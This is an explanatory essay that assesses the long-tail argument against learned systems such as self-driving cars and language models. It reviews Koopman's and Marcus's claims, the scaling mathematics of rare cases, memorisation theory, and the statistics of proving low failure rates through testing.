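# The track record of long-tail arguments against learned systems

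## What is the long-tail argument, and what did it predict?

The long-tail argument is an objection to computer systems that learn from examples. Critics say there are so many kinds of unusual situations that no collection of examples can cover them, so a system that depends on its examples will sooner or later meet a case it handles badly. They have raised this objection most often against self-driving cars, but also against machine translation, medical software, household robots and chatbots.

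One example is a crash in a Wall Street Journal video about driverless-car accidents, in which the obstacle was an overturned double trailer. Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist with about thirty years of work on self-driving safety, explained that the driving system had never trained on pictures of one and couldn't identify it. The trailer had lights, but in unusual positions. Koopman said a person would have seen that something big was in the road. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reprinted Koopman's words in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything* and told everyone who comments on AI to memorize at least the gist.

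### Training data and rare cases

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from fitting a model to examples, called training data. In an older style of programming, people would have written the rules by hand. Most of the learned systems in dispute are neural networks, which are made of many simple units. Training adjusts the connections between these units little by little until the outputs are right. A driving system can't rely on memorised examples, because no street scene repeats exactly. It has to generalise, which means giving good answers to inputs that were not in its training data, and it usually does so when the new inputs resemble the old ones.

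Koopman's essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (July 2026) describes what happens when it does not. Suppose the developers collected driving data on dry days and on wet days. A damp road after the rain has stopped falls between the two groups, and the software may treat it as fully dry or fully wet. A frozen or flooded road is far from both, and the software has no similar examples to rely on. Engineers call such inputs out-of-distribution because they come from conditions that differ from those in the developers' data.

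Developers can fix a missing condition, such as rain, by driving in it, recording the data and training again. A long tail, or heavy tail, consists of many kinds of case that are each rare but together common enough to matter. It is harder to deal with because developers may sample the right conditions and still miss some of these cases. Koopman compares this to studying a million Powerball tickets to learn how the game pays. The sample would probably contain no jackpot, since the odds are about one in 292 million, and probably no million-dollar prize either, though these are the prizes people care about. How much extra data helps depends on how many kinds of case there are and how rare each one is.

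Koopman defines an edge case as anything the training data lack or cover too thinly, whether or not people find it unusual. In ordinary speech the term means a rare or extreme case, and he thinks companies use it to dismiss embarrassing incidents. Under his definition, shorts in winter can be an edge case, and so can a high-visibility vest if the developers kept their test cars away from construction zones. Koopman's team once found an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently for that reason. Tech Brew (2026) used the term differently, reporting that many robotaxi mishaps, such as the trouble Waymo's cars have around school buses, don't count as edge cases because they are relatively common. Under Koopman's definition, they do count if the cars were trained on too few school buses.

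The individual things in the scene don't have to be new either. Any good driving dataset contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If a person is resting a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. But if a road worker is holding a pole with a stop sign on top, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The two images are nearly alike, and the main difference is whether the pole is fixed in the ground. A construction zone would be a useful clue, but it might be around the corner. Examples like this give the argument much of its force, because ordinary things can combine in far more ways than there are things.

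Koopman also writes that, unless the equipment was faulty, an autonomous vehicle that makes a mistake has by definition met an edge case. This is sensible advice to engineers, since it leaves them no excuse, but it isn't evidence for the long-tail argument. If every such mistake counts as an edge case, the claim that edge cases cause mistakes is true by definition. The overturned trailer illustrates the argument but doesn't test it, because a test needs a prediction that could have been wrong.

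### Marcus's version, from 1998 to 2026

Marcus made predictions of that sort well before there were robotaxis. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) argued against psychologists who hoped to explain the mind with neural networks alone, without rules or symbols. He gave a small network the very easy task of copying a ten-digit binary number from input to output. When he trained it on all 1,024 possible numbers, it mastered them. Then he trained it only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, so it never saw a 1 in the last place. It failed when tested on odd numbers. Given 1111111111, it returned 1111111110. Changing the number of units or layers, the learning rate or the order of the examples made no difference. People Marcus tested informally on a five-digit version expected the odd number to come back unchanged.

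The cause lies in the training method, called back-propagation. It changes each connection by this amount:

learning rate × error signal at the receiving unit × activity of the sending unit

If a sending unit always stands at 0, the product is 0 and its connections never change. At the output end, each unit's connections depend on that unit's own error, so training nine units to copy does not train the tenth, whose target has always been 0. Marcus noted that the network's answer fits its examples but differs from the answer people give. He called the region that the training examples span the "training space" and concluded that networks of this type could interpolate within it but not extrapolate beyond it. More examples of the same sort would not help, so a network that had learned "an X is an X" for 999 words would still fail on the thousandth.

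Jeff Elman, a cognitive scientist whose networks Marcus had criticised, replied the same year in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*. He accepted the result but was untroubled by it, because animals have the same limit. Cats that grow up without seeing horizontal stripes, for example, fail to develop the neurons that respond to them. Elman cared more about whether a network could use a familiar word in an unfamiliar position. He trained one on sentences from an artificial language in which "boy" never appeared as the object of a verb. After 5,000 training trials, the network still kept close to the raw statistics. After 10,000, it accepted "boy" as a continuation of "the girl talks to", because "boy" had otherwise appeared in the same contexts as "girl", "Sue" and "Bob". Elman noted that a network is less likely to fill the gap if a word is frequent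 everywhere except in one position. Marcus had seen a similar success in his own simulations and thought it shallow. Further training on the made-up sentence "John blickets Susan" made his network less likely to accept "John blickets Mary", whereas a person would become more likely to accept it or stay the same.

Both sets of simulations can be right, since they concern different gaps. But Marcus's 1998 result differs from the long-tail argument. His network lacked a whole feature, which no amount of similar data would have supplied. In the long-tail argument, a system could learn any one rare case from enough examples, but there are too many such cases. More miles of ordinary driving would not help a driving system with the gap Marcus found, but they would help one with a long-tail problem, though perhaps very slowly. Critics often conflate the two problems, which support quite different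 forecasts.

Twenty years later, Marcus's *Deep Learning* (2018) broadened the case into ten concerns about deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Several bear directly on rare cases: deep learning needs a great deal of data, presumes a largely stable world, and does well on much of a task while remaining easy to fool. Part of his evidence was a test in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang inserted distracting sentences into passages that sixteen question-answering models had to read. The models' mean accuracy fell from 75% to 36%. The paper is more guarded than Marcus's later essays. Most of the ten concerns include the words "thus far", and he wanted to keep deep learning as one tool among many.

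By August 2023 the tone had become more forceful. In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*, Marcus reprinted a 2016 interview in which he had said that driverless cars did well in clear weather in Palo Alto but would struggle with snow, New York drivers or a parade. He conceded that snow and rain had since become less of a problem, stood by the rest, and forecast similar trouble for automated doctors, automated psychiatrists, virtual assistants and home robots, "probably for years to come". He went further in his essay on the trailer, writing that nobody who understands the outlier problem can think artificial general intelligence is close, and that the industry built on ignoring it will collapse. In the interview *‘Not on the Best Path’*, he told Hoffmann that the 1998 finding still held for large language models, the networks behind chatbots.

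Later systems were harder to dismiss. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), Marcus gave that title to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He also took it as "massive vindication", because leaked source code showed a hand-written component around the language model, with 3,167 lines full of if-then branches. In November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, working with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long, in a language that computers can check (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*), and independent mathematicians verified the steps with several checking programs. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called the result amazing and said that current AI could not have produced it without months of guidance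 from Alpöge. Earlier that month, in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he still faulted language models for unreliability but allowed that there is an argument that things are improving.

This is partly a consistent position rather than a retreat, since Marcus had asked for mixed systems all along. But the leaked file shows only that the hand-written code exists, not how much it contributes to Claude Code's success. Measuring that would require changing the code and the language model one at a time. A mixed system's success also can't refute the claim that purely learned systems will fail, where "purely learned" means running without hand-written rules, separate checking layers, prepared maps or human help.

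### Compared with what?

Marcus holds that "symbolic systems have always been good for outliers". He is right about narrow formal tasks. The rule "add -ed" gives the past tense of a newly invented verb, and a calculator multiplies numbers that nobody has multiplied before. Hand-written AI has a worse record outside such tasks. As Marcus recalled in 2018, the Lighthill report of 1973 judged the AI of its day too brittle, narrow and shallow for practical work, and a slump in the field followed. Most AI programs of that period ran on rules that people had written. The expert systems of the 1980s, which encoded specialists' knowledge as if-then rules, earned the same reputation because they failed on cases their builders had not foreseen. The long-tail objection therefore also applies to hand-written systems, which are limited by their builders' foresight rather than by training data.

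Nobody disputes Marcus's rule for the trailer, "don't run into big things", but to follow it the car must first recognise that the shape ahead, with its lights in the wrong places, is a big thing. That requires recognising objects in images, the task at which deep learning pulled ahead of older methods in 2012.

Human drivers are the other obvious comparison. Koopman grants that humans have edge cases too, and thinks they cope because they notice that something feels wrong and slow down. But Koopman and Wu (2023), in *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles*, ask which human driver should be the comparison, and when and where. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, adds that the baseline rate for human drivers is difficult to determine because it varies so much with circumstances. A robotaxi could be safer than an average that includes drunk drivers and still be less safe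 than a careful, sober driver.

People also disagree about how to compare self-driving cars with human drivers. TechTalks' *Why deep learning won't give us level 5 self-driving cars* (2020) argued that accident counts are misleading because human mistakes are less weird, and that no driver in their right mind would steer straight into an overturned car or a parked fire truck. One reader replied that the accident rate is the metric that matters. They were arguing about separate predictions, one about the kinds of mistakes the cars would make and the other about how often they would crash.

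### Four predictions under one name

Someone who invokes the long tail may be making any of four claims, and each has its own way of failing.

| Claim | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier claim | Rare cases will keep learned systems from ever being good enough for general use | A learned system in general use that meets a standard fixed in advance |
| Delay claim | Rare cases will make deployment take much longer than promoters say | Deployment close to the promoters' date |
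| Help claim | Deployed systems will need human help, restricted conditions or parts that are not learned | A purely learned system in general use |
| Residual-failure claim | Systems with good average results will still fail on rare cases that people handle easily | A long record in which the failures come only where people fail too |

TechTalks made a conditional barrier claim, that deep learning would not reach human-level driving without some sort of abstraction and symbol manipulation. Koopman's early warning was narrower because it concerned only one method of development. His 2018 Safe Autonomy blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, raised the possibility that a heavy tail of surprises would defeat developers who simply drive, wait for a failure and fix it. In 2026 he made a help claim, that outside highly constrained conditions robotaxis are not viable for general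 use without remote assistants (people at a distance who advise the car when it is unsure). In the same passage he made a delay claim, that catching enough edge cases to live with the remaining risk is "easily a decade away", and hinted at a barrier with the words "if it can be done at all".

A single event can support one of these claims and weaken another. On 20 April 2026 a Waymo robotaxi drove into floodwater in San Antonio and was swept away, and the company recalled its US fleet to change the software. Eschaton's *edge cases* (2026), a blog post quoting the news report, concluded that robotaxis clearly work better than the blogger had expected but still depend on constant updates and intervention. That seems a fair reading. Waymo had a national fleet to recall, which counts against the strongest barrier claims. The flood incident supports the claim of residual failure less than it seems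 to, because human drivers also misjudge flooded roads, and the car had reportedly detected the flooding, so the trouble may not have been a failure to recognise it.

The events that prompted Marcus's 2023 essay also bear on different claims. California's utilities regulator allowed Cruise and Waymo to operate around the clock across San Francisco. Within days, one car got stuck in concrete and ten others stalled in a busy street after losing contact with their control centre. Marcus took all of this as confirmation of his argument. But the permission counts a little against the barrier claim, even if he was right that a licence does not prove the cars work. The stalled cars are good evidence for the help claim but have little to do with strange road scenes, so only the car stuck in concrete fits the argument about unfamiliar situations.

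### How to score a forecast

To score a forecast, we need to know who made it and when, what kind of system it was about, its deadline, and what would count as failure. These requirements apply to both optimists and sceptics.

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, told a Shanghai conference in July 2020 that he was confident his company would have "the basic functionality for level 5 autonomy complete this year". Level 5 means that the car can do all the driving in all circumstances. Musk expected to get there through software improvements to existing cars. His forecast had a clear deadline but did not clearly define what would count as failure. TechTalks pointed out at the time that "basic functionality" might not mean ready to deploy, and that Musk had not promised that regulators would agree. The forecast failed as an ordinary listener would have understood it. Musk had mentioned the long tail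 by name, as the last stretch of work once no fundamental challenges remained.

The same article predicted that there would be no driverless Teslas on the roads at the end of the year, "or anytime soon". The end-of-year prediction was right, but "anytime soon" gets no credit because it has no date.

Vague predictions are easy to defend afterwards because their terms aren't fixed. "Soon" can be moved to a later year, and "never" can't be confirmed at any date. "Good enough" is also vague unless the forecaster says how reliable a system must be. Russell Ong, whose employer labels edge-case data for clients, told Tech Brew that carmakers have learned the bar is closer to 99.997% than to 99.9%, which is the difference between three failures in 100,000 and 100. A forecaster who names no bar can later pick whichever suits the outcome. Sceptics do sometimes assess their own predictions. Marcus admitted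 in November 2026 that inflated company valuations had lasted a lot longer than he expected, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) grades his own earlier forecasts in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*.

A dated forecast is scored on its date. An undated forecast is refuted if the thing it ruled out happens, but it is not confirmed merely because that thing has not happened yet. An explanation given after a crash does not count as a prediction. The success of a mixed system neither refutes nor confirms a claim about purely learned systems.

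Driving, translation, games, medical imaging and robotics offer the longest public records to score, but they are not a random sample of what people have tried with learned systems. They are well known partly because some people made big promises about them and others objected. Few people predicted failure where learned systems were adopted without controversy. Projects that companies quietly scaled back are also easy to overlook. One that Marcus mentions is Facebook's M, which launched in August 2015 as a general-purpose assistant and ended up helping with a few well-defined tasks such as calendar entries. The five fields also differ in how serious a mistake is and in how much conditions change, since traffic varies in a way the rules of Go do not, so a tally of wins across them would not give the odds for a sixth field.

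## Why might rare cases be hard to learn from data?

Suppose a million kinds of odd situation can occur on the road, and a car meets each kind once per 100 million miles on average. A person could drive for a lifetime without meeting a given kind, but would meet an odd situation of some kind every 100 miles on average.

Suppose there are a million kinds of rare driving situation, and each occurs on average once every 100 million miles. If a developer collects 100 million miles of data, some kinds will appear three or four times by chance, and about 37% will not appear at all. A car trained on this data will still meet a new kind about every 270 miles. But after a billion miles of data, only about 45 kinds will be missing, and the car will meet a new one about every 2 million miles.

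*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) gives the general formula. If there are m equally common kinds of rare case, the share still unseen after n encounters is about e^(-n/m), where e is roughly 2.718. Here m is a million, and 100 million miles bring a million encounters, so the share is e^(-1), or 37%. With ten times the data, the share falls to e^(-10), or about 0.005%.

The example assumes that one sighting of each kind is enough, which is too optimistic. If the software needs five, then after a billion miles the car still meets a kind it has seen fewer than five times about once every 3,400 miles. A second billion miles would lengthen that interval to nearly 6 million miles. The example is also too pessimistic, because it treats every new kind as a failure. Hutter's imaginary learner is a lookup table, so it has answers only for the kinds it has stored. A car that coped with 999 out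 of 1,000 unfamiliar situations, perhaps just by slowing down, would meet a new kind every 270 miles but fail only once every 270,000.

### When some kinds are far rarer than others

Some kinds of situations are more common than others. A Zipf distribution is a common way to describe this unevenness. In it, the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to i^(-β). Word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow this pattern. The closer β is to 1, the larger the share of all occurrences that come from very rare kinds.

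After T encounters, the data contain most kinds with a frequency above 1/T and few of those below it. Since frequency falls as i^(-β), the kinds already seen reach down to about rank T^(1/β). The kinds beyond rank i add up to a share of about i^(1-β). Putting the two together gives:

unseen share ∝ T^(-(β-1)/β)

Hutter derives the same result in different notation. If β is 2, ten times as much data reduces the unseen share by about two thirds. If β is 1.25, the reduction is little more than a third. A car that met a new kind every 270 miles would then meet one every 430 miles. When all kinds were equally rare, the same tenfold increase raised that distance to 2 million miles. With β at 1.25, each halving of the unseen share takes 32 times as much data.

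So a lot depends on β. Values near 1.25 are plausible. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) estimated 1.23 from the frequencies of 65,026 scholarly concepts. But its estimates ranged from about 1 for broad fields to 3 or 4 for niche topics, and road hazards may be distributed differently from scholarly concepts. The power law also requires an endless supply of ever rarer kinds. If the number of kinds is finite, the decline eventually becomes exponential again, though perhaps long after the developer's funding runs out.

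### Why seeing a rare case may not be enough

The discussion so far has assumed that a system learns every case it has seen. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems, argue that neural networks don't always do so. They start from the fact that driving is ambiguous. A driver could often safely either merge or hold back, but the recording shows only the choice the driver made.

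Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the network slightly after each example or small batch. Ambiguous scenes therefore keep pushing the network back and forth, even after it has learned that both choices are acceptable. In the Mobileye model, 90% of the examples belong to one common kind with two correct answers, and a coin flip determines which of the two each example is labeled with. The other 10% belong to rare kinds whose frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, and each rare kind has one fixed answer.

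Take a rare kind that makes up a fraction p of the examples. Over T training steps it appears about pT times and always nudges the network in the same direction, so the signal grows as pT. The common examples meanwhile nudge at random. Random nudges partly cancel, so their total grows only as √T. They also spread over d dimensions, where d is the number of values in the network's input, and only about 1/√d of each nudge falls in the direction that matters for this rare case. The noise is therefore about √(T/d), and the comparison is:

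signal ÷ noise = pT ÷ √(T/d) = p√(Td)

The network can learn the case reliably only if this ratio is at least about 1, which requires T to be at least about 1/(d × p²). Because p is squared, a case that is ten times rarer needs a hundred times as much data to learn, although ten times as much would be enough to encounter it.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua then combine this with the Zipf distribution and find that the error falls as T^(-(β-1)/(2β)). This exponent is half the one for unseen cases. At β = 1.25 it is 0.1, so halving the error takes about a thousand times the data, compared with 32 times for unseen cases. They derive this for a network with a single hidden layer and conjecture that deeper networks would do even worse. They give no measured value of β for driving.

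### Is the measured exponent below 0.1?

Some evidence comes from real systems. According to the essay, the "Chinchilla law" for language models has error falling as T^(-α), where T is the amount of training data and α is below 0.1. Even at α = 0.1, cutting the error a hundredfold would take 100^10, or 10^20, times the data, which is more than any company could collect.

Chinchilla is a language model from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They fitted a formula to the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the unrounded numbers from the paper's source files:

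loss = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and D is the amount of training text. The exponent for data is therefore about 0.28, not below 0.1, and cutting the last term a hundredfold takes about 10^7 times as much data. Besiroglu and colleagues also found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and their own fit gives an exponent of 0.366. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports 0.353 for a different collection of text, and *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) sets the exponent to one third in advance and fits only the other constants.

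An exponent of 0.095 appears in an older paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which may be where the Mobileye figure comes from. That paper's formula has no floor, so it allows the loss to fall to zero. The Chinchilla formula has a floor of 1.69, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Subtracting the floor gives the right comparison here, since nobody could predict the coin flips in the Mobileye model either.

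| Where the exponent comes from | Exponent for data | Data needed to cut the error a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, no floor | 0.095 | 10^21 times |
| Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, as stated | 0.1 | 10^20 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.285 | 10^7 times |
| *Neural Scaling Universality* | 1/3 | 10^6 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 5 × 10^5 times |
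| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.366 | 3 × 10^5 times |

The essay's most striking number is therefore off by a factor of at least ten trillion. Simply collecting more data is still impractical, because even 300,000 times as much driving is out of reach for a company that already has a large fleet. No particular exponent is very reliable, either. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula fits the Chinchilla data rather poorly compared with more flexible methods. The loss is also an average over all text, so it can fall while the loss on rare words barely changes. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that larger models improved mainly on frequent words, without getting worse on rare ones.

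It is unclear whether rare cases set these exponents. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, trained networks on artificial sequences generated from layered rules, some much rarer than others. The Zipf distribution set the exponent when the network had to classify a whole sequence, as in Hutter's formula. But when it had to predict the next symbol, as language models do in training, the layered structure set the exponent and the Zipf distribution affected only the details of the curve. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the exponent from how quickly extra context makes text more predictable and how quickly the correlations between words fade with distance, without counting rare cases. So even if the language-model exponent had been 0.1, matching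 it with β = 1.25 would have been weak evidence about the tail.

### Sampling and simulation

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's derivation doesn't establish the "fundamental information-theoretic limits" they describe. Each rare kind of case in their model has one fixed answer, so a single example contains all the information needed to learn it. Hutter's lookup table would learn a case with frequency p the first time it appeared, after about 1/p examples. If a network needs more than that, the training method is the reason. With 10,000 dimensions, for instance, a case that makes up one example in a million should appear after about a million examples, but according to the formula the network needs about 100 million to learn it.

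Liu and Feng (2024) had described much the same difficulty two years earlier in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, and their version suggests leaving out the ordinary examples. Their theorem concerns problems in which those examples add noise but contribute nothing to learning on average. If the examples that matter make up a fraction p of the data, including the ordinary ones multiplies the variance of the training signal by at least 1/p, which is a million for events that occur once in a million examples. Liu and Feng call this growth exponential because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale. In the Mobileye model, leaving out the common examples would remove the coin flips and reduce the data requirement from the order of 1/p² to about 1/p.

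Developers can oversample rare examples, which means showing them to the network more often than they occur, or give them more weight, but they can't leave out ordinary driving because the car has to learn that too. Liu and Feng report that imbalances in driving data often exceed a million to one, while existing rebalancing methods usually handle less than a thousand to one. Developers also have to find the rare events in the ordinary footage, and they can't oversample a kind of event that is missing from the data.

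Liu and Feng also argue that rarity itself is the problem, whether or not the distribution is long-tailed. This is right for noise in training, since 1/p² applies to a rare case whatever the other cases look like. But the distribution's shape does affect how soon a fleet stops meeting new kinds of situation. It made the difference between meeting one every 430 miles and one every 2 million miles.

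Mobileye sells a remedy of this sort. *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), which the company published on the same day as the essay, introduced two tools, Meteor and Genario. Meteor starts from a failure, such as an obstacle the car missed, and proposes an explanation, perhaps that the system overlooks small, low objects that blend into the road. It then searches millions of hours of recordings for similar scenes to test the explanation and to train on. Genario makes synthetic versions of the scene with other weather, lighting and obstacles. Mobileye gives no figures for how much either tool reduces failures. The essay ends by pointing readers to Meteor, so Mobileye had a commercial reason to stress how little plain data collection achieves. That doesn't make the algebra wrong, and Mobileye says plainly that end-to-end learning (one network from camera to controls) may still work.

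Meteor also leaves aside "black swan" events, by which the company means combinations of conditions too unusual to train against. Simulation, which Waymo also uses, has a similar gap. It can produce a thousand variations on an obstacle that engineers have thought of or learned about from an earlier failure, but it helps much less with obstacles that nobody has thought of.

### Do rare cases have anything in common?

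The assumption about answers matters more than the one about sampling. In the Mobileye model, the answers to the rare cases can be chosen at random, so learning 10,000 of them doesn't help with the next one. This is a poor model of the overturned trailer that Koopman described, because the right response to a trailer on its side is also the right response to a fallen tree or an overturned bus.

*LongTail-Swap* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models handle rare words, compares models of the same size trained on either 10 million or 100 million words. On words that appeared the same number of times in training, the models with more text did better. The Mobileye formula predicts the opposite. A word that appears ten times in the larger collection is ten times rarer as a share of the text than one that appears ten times in the smaller. By the formula, its signal is the same and the noise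 is about three times greater, so the model should learn it less well. The comparison is between averages, since the words with ten appearances are not the same in both collections, and small language models are very different from self-driving cars. Still, the result suggests that common examples do more than get in the way. The extra text seems to have taught the models things about language that also applied to the rare words.

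Rarity also depends on the dataset. Overturned trailers may be almost absent from one company's driving footage but fairly common in news photographs. Pretraining on a broad range of text and images may therefore give a model many examples of them before it is trained on any driving data. Liu and Feng consider such models promising for this reason but warn that the models also make things up. They point out that people typically learn to drive in less than a hundred hours, far too few to encounter more than a handful of rare hazards. People bring many years of other experience to those lessons, which is also an argument for broad pretraining.

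### When memorising is the right thing to do

Critics sometimes treat memorising as a sign that a network hasn't really learned. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proved that on long-tailed data it can be necessary. Suppose a kind of case appears exactly once in a training set of n examples. It may be a freak that will practically never recur, so that remembering it is useless. Or it may be a kind with a frequency of around 1/n, which is likely to come up again. A single sighting can't show which of these it is. In a long-tailed distribution, kinds with a frequency near 1/n make up a large enough share of the total that a learner does best to remember all the one-offs, including the freaks. The simplest form of the theorem is:

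expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × expected number of one-off examples the learner gets wrong

Feldman considers 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, where the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, and a learner that fails to fit them adds about 7 percentage points to its error. With ten equally common classes, even the best possible learner gets about 15% wrong, because it has to guess the class of kinds that never appeared in the examples.

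Both sides of the long-tail dispute can use this result. It shows that memorising odd examples can be good practice, but the remaining 15% is the kind of failure sceptics have in mind. That figure again depends on labels that the learner can't work out from other cases. To extend the theorem from abstract points to data such as photographs, Feldman also assumes coupling, meaning that what a learner does with one example carries over to others of the same kind. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later found some support for this in experiments on standard image collections. They found pairs of similar, unusual pictures in which removing one from the training set made the network much less accurate on the other. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can also help a network with new combinations of them. However, a survey,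 *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), says it is unclear how far the theoretical settings apply to typical datasets.

### Rare facts in language models

Isolated facts are probably the closest real equivalent to the arbitrary answers in the Mobileye model, because nobody can work out the year a museum was founded from the founding years of other museums. If any rare cases are hard to learn from data, rare isolated facts should be, and they are.

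Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 language models on questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Among 93 models of known size, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although on reasoning tests small models have been catching up quickly with older, larger ones. In the most obscure tier, the leading models answered only 22–28% of the questions correctly, and Li thinks some of those answers were lucky guesses. Part of the trend with size comes from the design, because Li sorted the questions using six reference models and dropped those that a smaller one got right and a larger one got wrong. But this doesn't obviously explain why release date made no difference.

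Smith and colleagues found a similar pattern with academic references. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the references existed and had the right details. Accuracy followed an S-shaped curve as the logarithm of model size plus the logarithm of the number of papers on the topic increased. These two quantities explained 60% of the variation in the 16 models used for the main analysis. A larger model can therefore make up for a rarer topic, but it has to be several times larger to make much difference.

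Retrieval may be an obstacle as well as size. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate facts that a model has never stored from facts that it has stored but can't retrieve. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of 2,150 facts. But when asked in other ways, without reasoning first, they couldn't reliably produce between a quarter and a third of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, but it could recall only 63% of the stored rare facts, compared with 85% of the stored popular ones. Letting the model reason first raised recall by 20 points for rare facts and 11 points for popular ones.

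This seems to contradict Li, but the two studies probably looked at different parts of the tail. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that even a little-read Wikipedia article is about something fairly prominent. Li's hardest questions include some about the research fields of computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations. Reasoning before answering helped with Li's moderately difficult questions but made no difference in the most obscure tier, as one would expect if the models had never stored those facts.

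### How much the mathematics settles

If rare cases are unrelated, a learner has to encounter each one separately, because no training method can supply an arbitrary answer that the data don't contain. If the tail is also heavy enough, each further improvement requires many times more data than the last. These results are mathematically established, but none of the derivations uses measurements of real roads, so they can't establish whether the rare cases there are unrelated. Koopman's examples suggest a mixture. The overturned trailer falls under a rule that covers thousands of other obstacles, while the road worker's stop sign is an exception to a rule.

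## How much testing shows that failures are rare?

A system can be reliable long before anyone can show that it is. The Bell telephone switches in the United States ran on complex software, and until a large outage in January 1990 they reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes of downtime a year. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites the switches as evidence that very reliable products exist. But that evidence came from many copies in everyday service. The first switch may have been just as good on its first day, when nobody could have proved it. A short clean test therefore doesn't let promoters conclude that the rare failures are gone, but sceptics can't take the missing proof as a sign that the system is unreliable.

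### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials. The chance of no failures at all is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, n trials would pass without a failure less than 5% of the time. If one of the n trials fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

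| Trials | Limit on the failure rate after no failures | Limit after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 63 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 630 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 6,300 |

A carmaker would need 3,000 trials without a failure to show 99.9% reliability, and 100,000 to show the 99.997% that Russell Ong mentioned to Tech Brew. By the same arithmetic, an AI agent that finishes 300 test tasks without a mistake could still fail at one task in a hundred.

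Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that nobody saw in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The limit also depends more on the size of the trial than on the drug. Regulators' guidance applies the rule to some side effects that doctors report only after a drug goes on sale, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make a side effect look more common than it is.

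The rule is convenient for long-tail problems because nobody has to list the rare cases. If the trials are a fair sample of use, the limit applies to all failures combined, including kinds that no engineer has imagined.

### How many miles without a death?

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), from the American research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a trial. In 2013, crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

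A car exactly as safe as the average human driver would have only a 5% chance of passing this test. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and a second would raise it to about 580 million.

Showing an improvement usually takes much longer, because it means telling two similar numbers apart. Suppose the cars cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the cars about 99. Chance alone typically moves a count of 99 up or down by about 10 (its square root), so the gap of 25 is only two and a half times the usual random variation. That is just enough for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at 95% confidence. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles, by Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

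| What the researchers count | Human rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed to show parity | Miles needed to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Large improvements are easier to show. A fleet with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would have a more than 80% chance of driving 580 million miles with two or fewer deaths.

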